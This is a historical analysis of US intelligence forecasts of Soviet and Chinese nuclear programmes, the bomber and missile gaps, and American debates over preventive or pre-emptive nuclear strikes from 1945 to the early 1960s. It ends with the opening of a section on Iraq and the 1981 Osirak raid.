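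Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveilance* reproduces an early list of possible causes that includes an explosion, a volcano north of Japan, an accident at a Soviet atomic plant and stray gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford. Scientists identified the cause by analysing the fission products, the fragments that remain when atoms split. These decay at different known rates, so their proportions show roughly when the reaction took place. Meteorologists traced the air mass backwards, British aircraft sampled it as it passed north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rain water from Alaska and Washington. The evidence pointed to a plutonium bomb that had exploded between 26 and 29 August.

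Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier the CIA's estimators, who were out of touch with their scientific colleagues, had circulated a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the agency had been wrong by "a few months". That was true of the earliest date it had thought possible, but its most probable date was wrong by nearly four years.

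### The advocates of preventive war

Groves was among the first to propose striking a rival's atomic programme. In January 1946 he wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country not firmly allied with it to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. He expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, so he had less reason to hurry than almost anyone in Washington.

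In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) finds similar ideas throughout the armed forces. General Orvil Anderson wrote in an official bombing survey that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy America. In a secret memorandum, Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini wanted American forces ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to the White House, they bracketed the passages on striking first so that the president could decide.

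Gentile uses "preventive" broadly, to include strikes against an enemy who is preparing an attack. By this report's definitions, the Bikini board was at least partly recommending pre-emption. Anderson's doctrine was plainly preventive, because it required only that the enemy be building the wrong kind of force.

The debate became public in 1950, after the Korean War began. In August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson told a journalist that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. He was assuming that the Air Force knew where all the sites were, though American intelligence had missed a working plutonium reactor a year earlier. The Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his command. Truman, who later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, said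 in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

### NSC 68 and Eisenhower

By then Truman's advisers had rejected preventive war in writing. Between February and April 1950 Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting of a new national strategy, the National Security Council's *NSC-68*. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn. *NSC-68* considers preventive war as one of four courses and rejects it on military and moral grounds. It argues that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, that their armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It still allows for pre-emption, and calls for American forces to strike before a Soviet blow lands if they can.

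The Harmon Report, an official study of May 1949, supported the military argument. It estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight.

The missed date also made forecasters more pessimistic. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could bomb the north-western United States and return home, and NSC 68 forecast 25 to 45 Soviet bombs by mid-1951 and 200 by mid-1954. Burr reports that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. A widely used later count by the Natural Resources Defense Council gives about 150 bombs for 1954, so the forecast for 1954 was closer than the one for 1951. Estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles later in the 1950s were too high by a much wider margin.

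Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) is the main study of how seriously officials took preventive war in these years. Trachtenberg finds support for considering it at the top of the government, though the strategist Bernard Brodie had remembered it as a live issue only for a small, earnest minority. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of an endless arms race threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to bring on a war deliberately before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief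 of staff, objected that this would betray the country's principles.

Some scholars in Jervis (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, which reviews Trachtenberg's later essays, think he gives too much weight to preventive war. His documents show that senior people discussed it, and Eisenhower's letter is hard to dismiss as a fringe view, but the documents do not show that anyone with the power to order such a war came close to doing so.

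Eisenhower's policy papers changed over the same period. Officials drafted a ban on "aggressive actions involving force against Soviet bloc territory" for his 1953 strategy, NSC 162/2, but he said he would prefer to remove the paragraph. In late 1954 his advisers prepared the next full statement of policy, under which the United States and its allies were to reject preventive war and any act meant to provoke war. By then Eisenhower had asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left the continent in ruins and without government from the Elbe to Vladivostok. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance achievable or safe. Eisenhower's remark supports this, though his letter of the year before shows that he had not always considered the question settled.

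### Whether a correct date would have changed the decision

In the earlier calculation, the case for striking depends on the size of the expected decline, not its date. American leaders expected the Soviet bomb in 1953, four years later than it came. This mistake allowed them to put off deciding, though it did not make war less attractive to them. The American monopoly ended while they still thought they had years left.

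If the CIA had told Truman in 1947 that the Soviets would test an atomic bomb in two years, the advocates of war would have had a stronger case for acting soon, but not a much better plan. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and technicians needed days to assemble one. The Harmon Report concluded that even a much larger attack probably would not end a war. Truman would have been starting a long war, with Soviet troops probably on the Rhine or beyond, to delay a weapon he did not expect the Soviets to use soon.

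Truman's response to the Soviet test of August 1949 is better evidence of how he would have acted on a correct forecast than any guess about 1947. He then knew the date of the test, his advisers were forecasting rapid Soviet growth, and the United States still had a lead of more than a hundred bombs, yet he chose to arm rather than attack. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) attributes much of this restraint to a belief, shared by politicians and the public, that the United States should not start preventive wars. Because that belief did not depend on when the Soviets would test, a correct forecast would more probably have brought forward the build-up of 1950, or encouraged those who, like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

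Waiting did have drawbacks. Burr links the Soviet bomb to Stalin's decision to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950. The extract from *Ethical Realism* published as VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006) treats the peaceful end of the Cold War as a complete vindication of containment and adds that the Soviet Union was always much weaker than it seemed. That weakness means that advocates of war had overestimated the long-run growth of Soviet power, even while the CIA underestimated the speed of the bomb programme. But the peaceful outcome does not establish that the risk was small, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

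### Estimates of the Chinese bomb, 1960–1964

China began its nuclear programme in the 1950s with Soviet help, which Moscow withdrew in 1959 and 1960. By the early 1960s the CIA had satellite photographs of Chinese territory, and from 1962 pilots from Taiwan flew American U-2 spy planes over it. The US intelligence agencies set out their agreed judgements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which also recorded dissents, and in shorter special estimates.

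| Date of estimate | First Chinese test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Probably 1963, but possibly as early as 1962 or as late as 1964 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 if all went well, but probably later, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the earliest, but late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties |
| August 1964 | Probably after the end of 1964 |

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The July 1963 estimate was sound. The agencies had their best photographs for the August 1964 estimate, but it was the only one whose main judgement was clearly wrong.

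The agencies expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. They had mistaken a nuclear fuel factory at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, for a small plutonium reactor. They also knew of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, on the Yellow River, but its main building looked too small to enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade, so they did not expect weapons-grade uranium from it for years. The plant produced some in January 1964, and China used it in its first bomb.

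By August 1964 new photographs had convinced the agencies that a site at Lop Nor, in the western desert, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they estimated that a bomb would take at least 18 months from the start-up of the suspected reactor at Baotou, which they thought had begun work no earlier than late 1963, so they considered a test before mid-1965 unlikely. Much as the CIA had done over Bitterfeld, they trusted their theory of the fuel supply over direct evidence that the programme was further ahead. This time, though, they warned that a test before the end of the year was possible. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced on 29 September that one might come soon. American scientists who analysed the debris from the test were surprised to find uranium instead of plutonium.

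### The study of a strike on China

President Kennedy took the Chinese programme more seriously than most of his advisers did. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that China might be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s on. William Foster, who headed the government's arms control agency, recalled him musing that an unidentified aircraft might destroy the few Chinese facilities. In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to stop the programme, from pressing China to accept a test ban to sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike.

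On 15 July 1963 Kennedy also instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed these efforts in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), take Kennedy's interest seriously, although he never ordered an attack.

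The case against a strike came mainly from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In a June 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China, while China would have few bombs and would not soon be able to reach America with them. He expected China's leaders to use the bomb for prestige and to deter an attack, and to remain cautious about fighting.

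In April 1964 he compared four ways of attacking the facilities: open bombing by the United States, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and an airborne raid by Taiwanese troops. He thought a successful attack might delay the programme by four or five years. But the United States might not know where all the important facilities were, China could rebuild or retaliate against its neighbours, and an unprovoked attack would damage America's standing. He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify an attack, except perhaps as part of a war that China had already started.

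Johnson was right to doubt the target list. A raid on only the supposed reactor at Baotou would have wrecked a fuel factory and left China with the enriched uranium for its October test. The United States would have been right that China was building a bomb, but the attack would not have delayed it.

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, defence secretary Robert McNamara, CIA director John McCone and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy met to settle the question. They preferred letting China test a bomb to launching an unprovoked American attack, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed. They left open an attack if war with China broke out for other reasons, and they wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that the Soviet government already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

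The president had other reasons to wait, with an election seven weeks away and a growing war in Vietnam. But the decision also fits the theory of preventive war, because his advisers expected only a small shift in power and had no easy way to prevent it. The late test date they had been given in August may have reduced the urgency, though they knew it might be wrong and said they would accept a test.

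### How the forecasts of Chinese behaviour held up

In December 1964 George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had underrated the dangers of a nuclear-armed China, including its effect on other countries that might want a bomb, and that Washington should reconsider a strike. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, but Japan did not build one.

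On the day of its first test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It sent more than 300,000 engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam over several years but avoided a ground war with the United States. The clearest exception to the forecast that China would be cautious was its border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol despite Moscow's far larger arsenal. By then American leaders were coming to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone who debated a strike on China in 1963 had foreseen that President Nixon would visit Beijing in 1972.

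Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that American alarm about nuclear dangers, including threats of preventive war, has been out of proportion to the threat. Kennedy's fears of China support that argument, but his officials also produced the analysis that corrected those fears. China's technical progress was uneven. It tested a thermonuclear bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test and faster than any of the earlier nuclear powers, but it did not deploy a missile that could reach all of the United States until 1981.

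## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

The CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. Over the next decade, American intelligence made the opposite mistake and predicted far more bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union built. The "bomber gap" was an expected Soviet lead in aircraft that could reach the United States. It gave way in 1957 to the "missile gap", an expected lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, Americans calculated the missile gap by comparing their own planned missiles with an estimate of future Soviet strength.

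Either forecast could have supported an argument for preventive war, but American leaders responded by building more weapons.

### Counting bombers in Moscow

In April 1954 American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and saw at least twelve, and perhaps twenty, of a new jet bomber that Americans called the Bison. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account is reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Air Force intelligence concluded that the Soviets had already built 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, at the Aviation Day display, the attachés counted 28 Bisons in three formations, and the Air Force again assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

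The air shows seemed to support a much larger forecast, which the Air Force was deriving from evidence about a single factory. The attachés could watch the Fili plant in Moscow, which assembled all the Bisons. New aircraft flew from there to a military airfield and never came back, so each take-off was a delivery. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German wartime aerial photographs and calculated how many bombers an efficient factory of that size could make. They then applied the "learning curve", a rule that American manufacturers used to predict how output rises as workers gain experience. Finally, they assumed that the plant worked two shifts and that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached its peak. If a second shift and a second plant each roughly double output, these two assumptions make the forecast about four times as large.

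On this basis the agencies predicted in their 1956 National Intelligence Estimate that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons. American targeting studies separately suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy everything that analysts assumed they wanted to destroy, so analysts who believed the Soviets had this aim found it easier to believe the production estimate.

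The CIA's economists, under Edward Proctor, were allowed only to estimate the cost of the Soviet armed forces, but this gave them a reason to ask for data on bombers. They found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 in the attachés' photographs, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made. The aircraft ending in 24 and 31 were made about as far apart in time as those ending in 22 and 24, so the plant had no time to build any ending in 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the plant was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and that output was therefore about half the official figure. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

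In July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the Soviet Union, and its photographs of bomber bases showed far fewer Bison bombers than the Air Force had expected. Historians usually put the Soviet heavy bomber force of the early 1960s at about 150 aircraft. The Air Force's forecast had affected American spending before anyone disproved it. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

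### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Air Force could now give up its bomber forecast without changing its view of Soviet aims, because the Soviets seemed to have chosen missiles over bombers.

Analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, but by December 1957 they expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). In November they had thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. In December they changed that estimate to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready in 1961.

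In the CIA's December estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), analysts wrote that they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles. Kaplan believes that Air Force intelligence simply reused the earlier figure of 500 bombers, changing "bombers" to "ICBMs". The word "arbitrarily" supports him, but the analysts could also have reached 500 again by starting from the same list of American targets.

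Americans could follow the Soviet missile programme best through its test flights, which they tracked with radar in Turkey and equipment that picked up signals from missiles in flight. By August 1958 they had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the CIA had to be missing some. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready for use, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy 100 of them must have flown more than six. He could instead have inferred that no large deployment was coming, a conclusion that Dulles's staff accepted only slowly over the following months. An official committee looked for the missing tests and found none. It suggested that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

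Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, describe how in August 1959 a panel of American missile experts interpreted the Soviet tests. In November 1958, after ten Soviet test flights, the panel had expected another 20 to 30 by July, but the Soviets made only 15 more by August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

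In February 1960 the agencies forecast Soviet launchers as well as missiles for the first time, because a missile can't be fired without a launcher. The low end of their range assumed one missile factory and the high end two. General James Walsh, who headed Air Force intelligence, dissented because he thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, which would take a larger force. By August the agencies disagreed so much that they attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the next estimate.

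The table sets the main forecasts beside later counts. From 1960 the figures are for ICBM launchers.

| Estimate | Forecast for | Agreed or CIA figure | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1960–61 | 500 heavy bombers | – | 600–800 Bisons | About 150 heavy bombers |
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 ICBMs | – | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | Low end | 185 | 4 |
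| | Mid-1962 | 250–350 | Low end | 385 | 38 |
| | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | Low end | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| | Mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| | Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | – | – | About 4 |

The February 1960 forecast was proportionally worst for the nearest date, mid-1961, for which its range was 35 to 50 times too high. The range for mid-1963 was only four to five times too high, because by then the Soviets were deploying a better missile. The absolute error still grew, from at most 196 launchers to at least 259.

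In June 1961 analysts were still estimating missile numbers in much the same way as they had estimated bomber numbers. In an annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they assumed that one large factory, which they had not identified, could build 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak and had taken about 18 months, from early 1959, to reach that rate. It would have made 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for military use after tests and space launches.

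They thought the construction of launch sites, which took 18 to 24 months, limited the Soviets more than the supply of missiles did. They estimated that the Soviets were adding 50 to 100 launchers a year, based partly on what they called their "sense" of the programme's tempo. The Army and Navy had the same evidence but rejected this rate and estimated that only "a few" launchers were ready.

### Looking for launch sites

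Nobody in Washington had positively identified an ICBM launch site outside the Soviet test range. This could mean that hardly any sites existed or that the Americans had not looked in the right places. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for an arms control agreement. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was due to photograph Plesetsk, in northern Russia, where they were deploying their first ICBMs.

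Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, learned from American contractors what a missile force required and estimated that 500 Soviet missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers. Work on that scale should have left traces even in a closed country, and he could find none. Air Force intelligence instead took the lack of evidence as a sign that collection was failing. In June 1961 its chief listed six areas where he thought the evidence of deployment was reasonably good and about 20 more that were possible. He added that if some of them proved mistaken, others would undoubtedly turn up to replace them, which meant that no search could have disproved his forecast.

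In August 1960 Corona, the first American spy satellite, returned its first film. The flight yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 missions over the country. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but later flights covered so much territory that analysts could begin to rule places out as missile sites. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

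Analysts found another clue in an explosion at the test range in October 1960, which killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. They gradually worked out that the missile that exploded was a new type. The forecasts had assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of their first ICBM, the SS-6, but the Soviets were already moving on to its successor.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" of their estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now put the number of launchers at 10 to 25 and expected little increase over the next few months. Even this was too high, since the Soviets had deployed only four ICBMs, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

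The CIA later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The SS-6 weighed about 225 tonnes, had to travel by rail and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. It remained an excellent rocket for launching satellites, and Soviet engineers kept testing it. American analysts took the continued tests as their best evidence that a large deployment was coming.

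### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

Analysts can estimate from a factory's floor space and labour shifts how many bombers it could make, but not how many a government will order. In March 1957 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* dated Soviet missiles by the earliest probable years in which the Soviets "could have" produced them in series. Politicians then treated such dates as a Soviet schedule. They also compared the largest force the Soviets could have with the force the United States was planning, which would show a gap even if the two countries had identical programmes.

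Neil McElroy, Eisenhower's defence secretary, testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate committees investigating the matter, demanded to know why the government had changed the "yardstick". The change was sensible, but in an election year it looked like an attempt to hide bad news.

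It also failed to correct the forecast, since the agencies published their range of 140 to 200 launchers after making it. They had no evidence from inside the Soviet government of its intentions, so they asked what size of force would be useful to it. In 1961 they calculated that about 50 launchers could destroy the 25 largest American urban areas, about 100 might cripple the bomber bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), and 200 might also cripple the less protected missile sites. They admitted that they had used American standards for how much damage an attacker would want to do. The Soviets may well have wanted such a force, but not enough to build it with SS-6 missiles.

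Sherman Kent, who supervised the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the ICBM was too important to leave out. A reader could not tell from a range of 50 to 100 launchers that they had been reluctant to give one.

The State Department's intelligence chief defended the older approach. He thought the Soviets probably had between 75 and 125 launchers in mid-1961 but might have 200, and he argued that policymakers needed the higher figure because they had to prepare for it. This is reasonable advice for a government deciding how well to protect its bombers, but dangerous for one considering a preventive war. Suppose a state's best estimate of its later chance of winning is 55 per cent and the worst case is 40. In the earlier calculation, leaders who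 plan their defences around the worst case spend more than they need to, but those who use it to decide whether to attack start a needless war.

### Secrecy, bluff and budgets

Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible. Officials moved missile equipment at night, kept foreigners away from most of the country and gave missile troops false addresses for their telegrams. In February 1959 Khrushchev falsely announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June, Proctor and Inlow accepted the claim as fact in a paper for the CIA's leadership. The bluff may have discouraged an American attack by making it look more dangerous, but it also helped persuade Americans to build far more missiles than the Soviets had.

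The services' estimates closely matched their budget interests. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. SAC's intelligence officers had an even stronger interest and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. But budget interests don't fully explain the estimates, because the CIA had no bombers or missiles to buy and its estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's until 1961. The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates, but this was not a good reason to trust them over the others, since the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

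British intelligence is a useful comparison because it took no part in this contest over American budgets and worked from very similar evidence, in some cases perhaps the same raw reports. Its estimates of Soviet ICBMs between 1957 and 1961 were more accurate, so the evidence did not require a prediction of hundreds. But for most of the period the Americans made better estimates of medium-range missiles, which could reach Britain, and the new evidence of 1961 strongly supported their figures. British analysts therefore seem to have had better assumptions about ICBMs rather than a better method in general, and analysts in both countries were slow to give up their initial assumptions.

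The CIA reviewed its part in the affair in a 1968 paper, which it filed as CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Howard Stoertz, who wrote it, accepted that the estimates were grossly too high and had contributed to the crisis, but denied that they caused it. He blamed the crisis on the way Soviet tests and satellites affected everyone concerned, and on the public habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans. The agencies had neither made such comparisons nor published their figures.

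Stoertz had worked on the estimates, so he was partly judging his own work. His defence is fair when applied to the public alarm, since Symington and other senators relied mostly on high Air Force figures and did not know how much the agencies disagreed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, were no better informed after 1958. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought this a cautious range, because nobody had told them that some agencies expected only 50. But the agencies supplied the Soviet figure for comparisons with American forces, and that figure was wrong.

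### The Gaither report and Eisenhower's restraint

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts, initially led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study how the country could protect itself against nuclear attack. The panel reported on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. Its members feared that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground by 1959 or 1960. They recommended keeping bombers on alert, raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. Together these measures would cost more than $40 billion over several years.

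The Gaither panel also expected that once SAC was on proper alert, the United States would be able to make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union even after a surprise Soviet attack. American relative strength might never be so great again, so the panel suggested that this could be the best time to negotiate, although a supporter of preventive war would have seen it as the time to attack.

Some officers talked of striking first. Robert Sprague, who took over the panel when Gaither fell ill, recalled long afterwards that General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, had told him he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them gathering for an attack. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy. The story depends on Sprague's memory and describes pre-emption rather than preventive war. It is relevant because an officer with such a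 policy needs reliable warning, and SAC had the most alarmist intelligence staff.

Eisenhower had already rejected preventive war in his formal policy, and he did not share the panel's sense of emergency. After Sputnik he sped up several missile programmes and the Air Force dispersed its bombers, but he refused the national shelter programme and resisted demands for much larger forces. He reportedly told panel members that after a nuclear war there would not be enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

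In 1958 Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and reported that they rested on assumptions about production, including a second Bison factory that the Soviets had never built. Eisenhower then felt safer in doubting the new gap, which had similar origins. When Senator Symington brought him a letter in August 1958 claiming that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, Eisenhower answered that the senator's Air Force sources could not know everything. He would not tell Symington about the U-2 or the radar in Turkey. Secrecy protected these sources, but the people arguing publicly about the gap lacked the better information they provided.

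### Kennedy's build-up and the first-strike study

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, so he had some knowledge of the official estimates. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. The agencies still expected about 150 Soviet launchers by the following summer, and the Air Force expected 200, so Kennedy could cite experts in good faith.

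In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no missile gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. Kennedy accelerated production of the Minuteman, a new ICBM, and of submarines carrying the Polaris missile. SAC wanted far more. Gresham, in a popular history, links its commander, General Thomas Power, to a figure of 10,000 Minutemen. The government settled on 1,000 after the September estimate had removed the original reason for hurry. By then the build-up had supporters in Congress and the services, and American officials still expected the Soviet force to grow. Many historians think the American lead was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

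Correcting the forecast also made an attack look more practicable. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev was demanding that Western troops leave Berlin, and Kennedy had to consider what to do if fighting began there and the West started to lose. The existing war plan called for an immediate attack on thousands of targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, which its planners expected to kill more than half the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed an alternative in a memorandum of 5 September. About 55 bombers would fly in low, avoiding the warning a larger force would give, and attack some 88 points at bomber bases and missile sites. Kaysen thought this might disable most of the Soviet force able to reach the United States and kill between half a million and a million people.

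The plan made sense only because the Soviets had so few ICBMs. If they had actually possessed 150 or 200 launchers in unknown places, 55 bombers could not have destroyed enough of them. The overestimate of present Soviet strength had therefore partly protected the Soviet Union, much as the French overestimate of German troops had protected Germany in the Rhineland in 1936.

The study was not a plan for preventive war in the strict sense, because a war over Berlin, not the future growth of Soviet power, would have prompted the attack. Kennedy took it seriously enough to ask about it. The State Department's *September 1961* includes a list of questions that his military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, sent on 19 September for a meeting between the president and General Power. One was whether the United States could achieve surprise if it chose to turn a local conflict into a general war. At the meeting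 the next day, Power said that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year. He added that the United States should strike first if general nuclear war was inevitable.

Kennedy did not adopt the plan. Several of his advisers were appalled by it, and others doubted that it would work. If the bombers missed even a few weapons, the Soviets could kill millions of Americans. The new estimate had also confirmed that the Soviets had many medium-range missiles, which could destroy much of Western Europe. In October Khrushchev withdrew his deadline for a settlement on Berlin. A few days later the government used its knowledge of the nuclear balance to make its threats more credible, by having the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announce in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior.

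### Why the forecasts led to arming

Arming was a better answer to the expected decline than preventive war because the decline came from particular weapons, and the United States could buy weapons too. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that 1961 might offer Soviet leaders their best chance to impose their will, since after that the United States would have many missiles in protected sites. In 1961 they calculated that the Soviets would need several thousand launchers to threaten the sites planned from 1963 on. American leaders therefore expected a few dangerous years but not a lasting decline. Levy argues that states are readier to fight over permanent shifts, which would predict restraint in this case. German leaders before 1914 had found it much harder to see how they could keep pace with Russia.

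The agencies also assumed that the Soviet Union did not intend to start a general war, and they repeated this judgement after Sputnik in the *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1958. But the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that Soviet leaders might be tempted to attack if they could destroy SAC on the ground, whatever they had intended beforehand. He proposed a force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which would reduce the value of a Soviet first strike without requiring an American one.

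Eisenhower evidently thought a nuclear war would do so much harm, even to the winner, that no forecast of Soviet missiles, accurate or not, could justify one. Kennedy had better reason to attack in September 1961 than Eisenhower had during the missile gap, because he knew that the Soviets were weak and that they were developing better missiles, but he also waited. By mid-1963 the Soviets had 91 launchers, more than twenty times as many as in 1961, but the United States had added even more over the same period.

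## Iraq's weapons programmes, 1981–2003

American leaders responded to the bomber and missile gaps by building more weapons, but Iraq's opponents used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it expected the reactor to give Iraq a bomb. The United States invaded in 2003 at least partly because it believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Both countries overestimated Iraq's progress towards a bomb. In the years between the two attacks, American intelligence underestimated Iraq and missed much of a large secret nuclear programme. That failure contributed heavily to the overestimate of 2002.

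### The reactor at Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would not supply one. Israel had good reason to distrust Iraq's intentions, because in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating.

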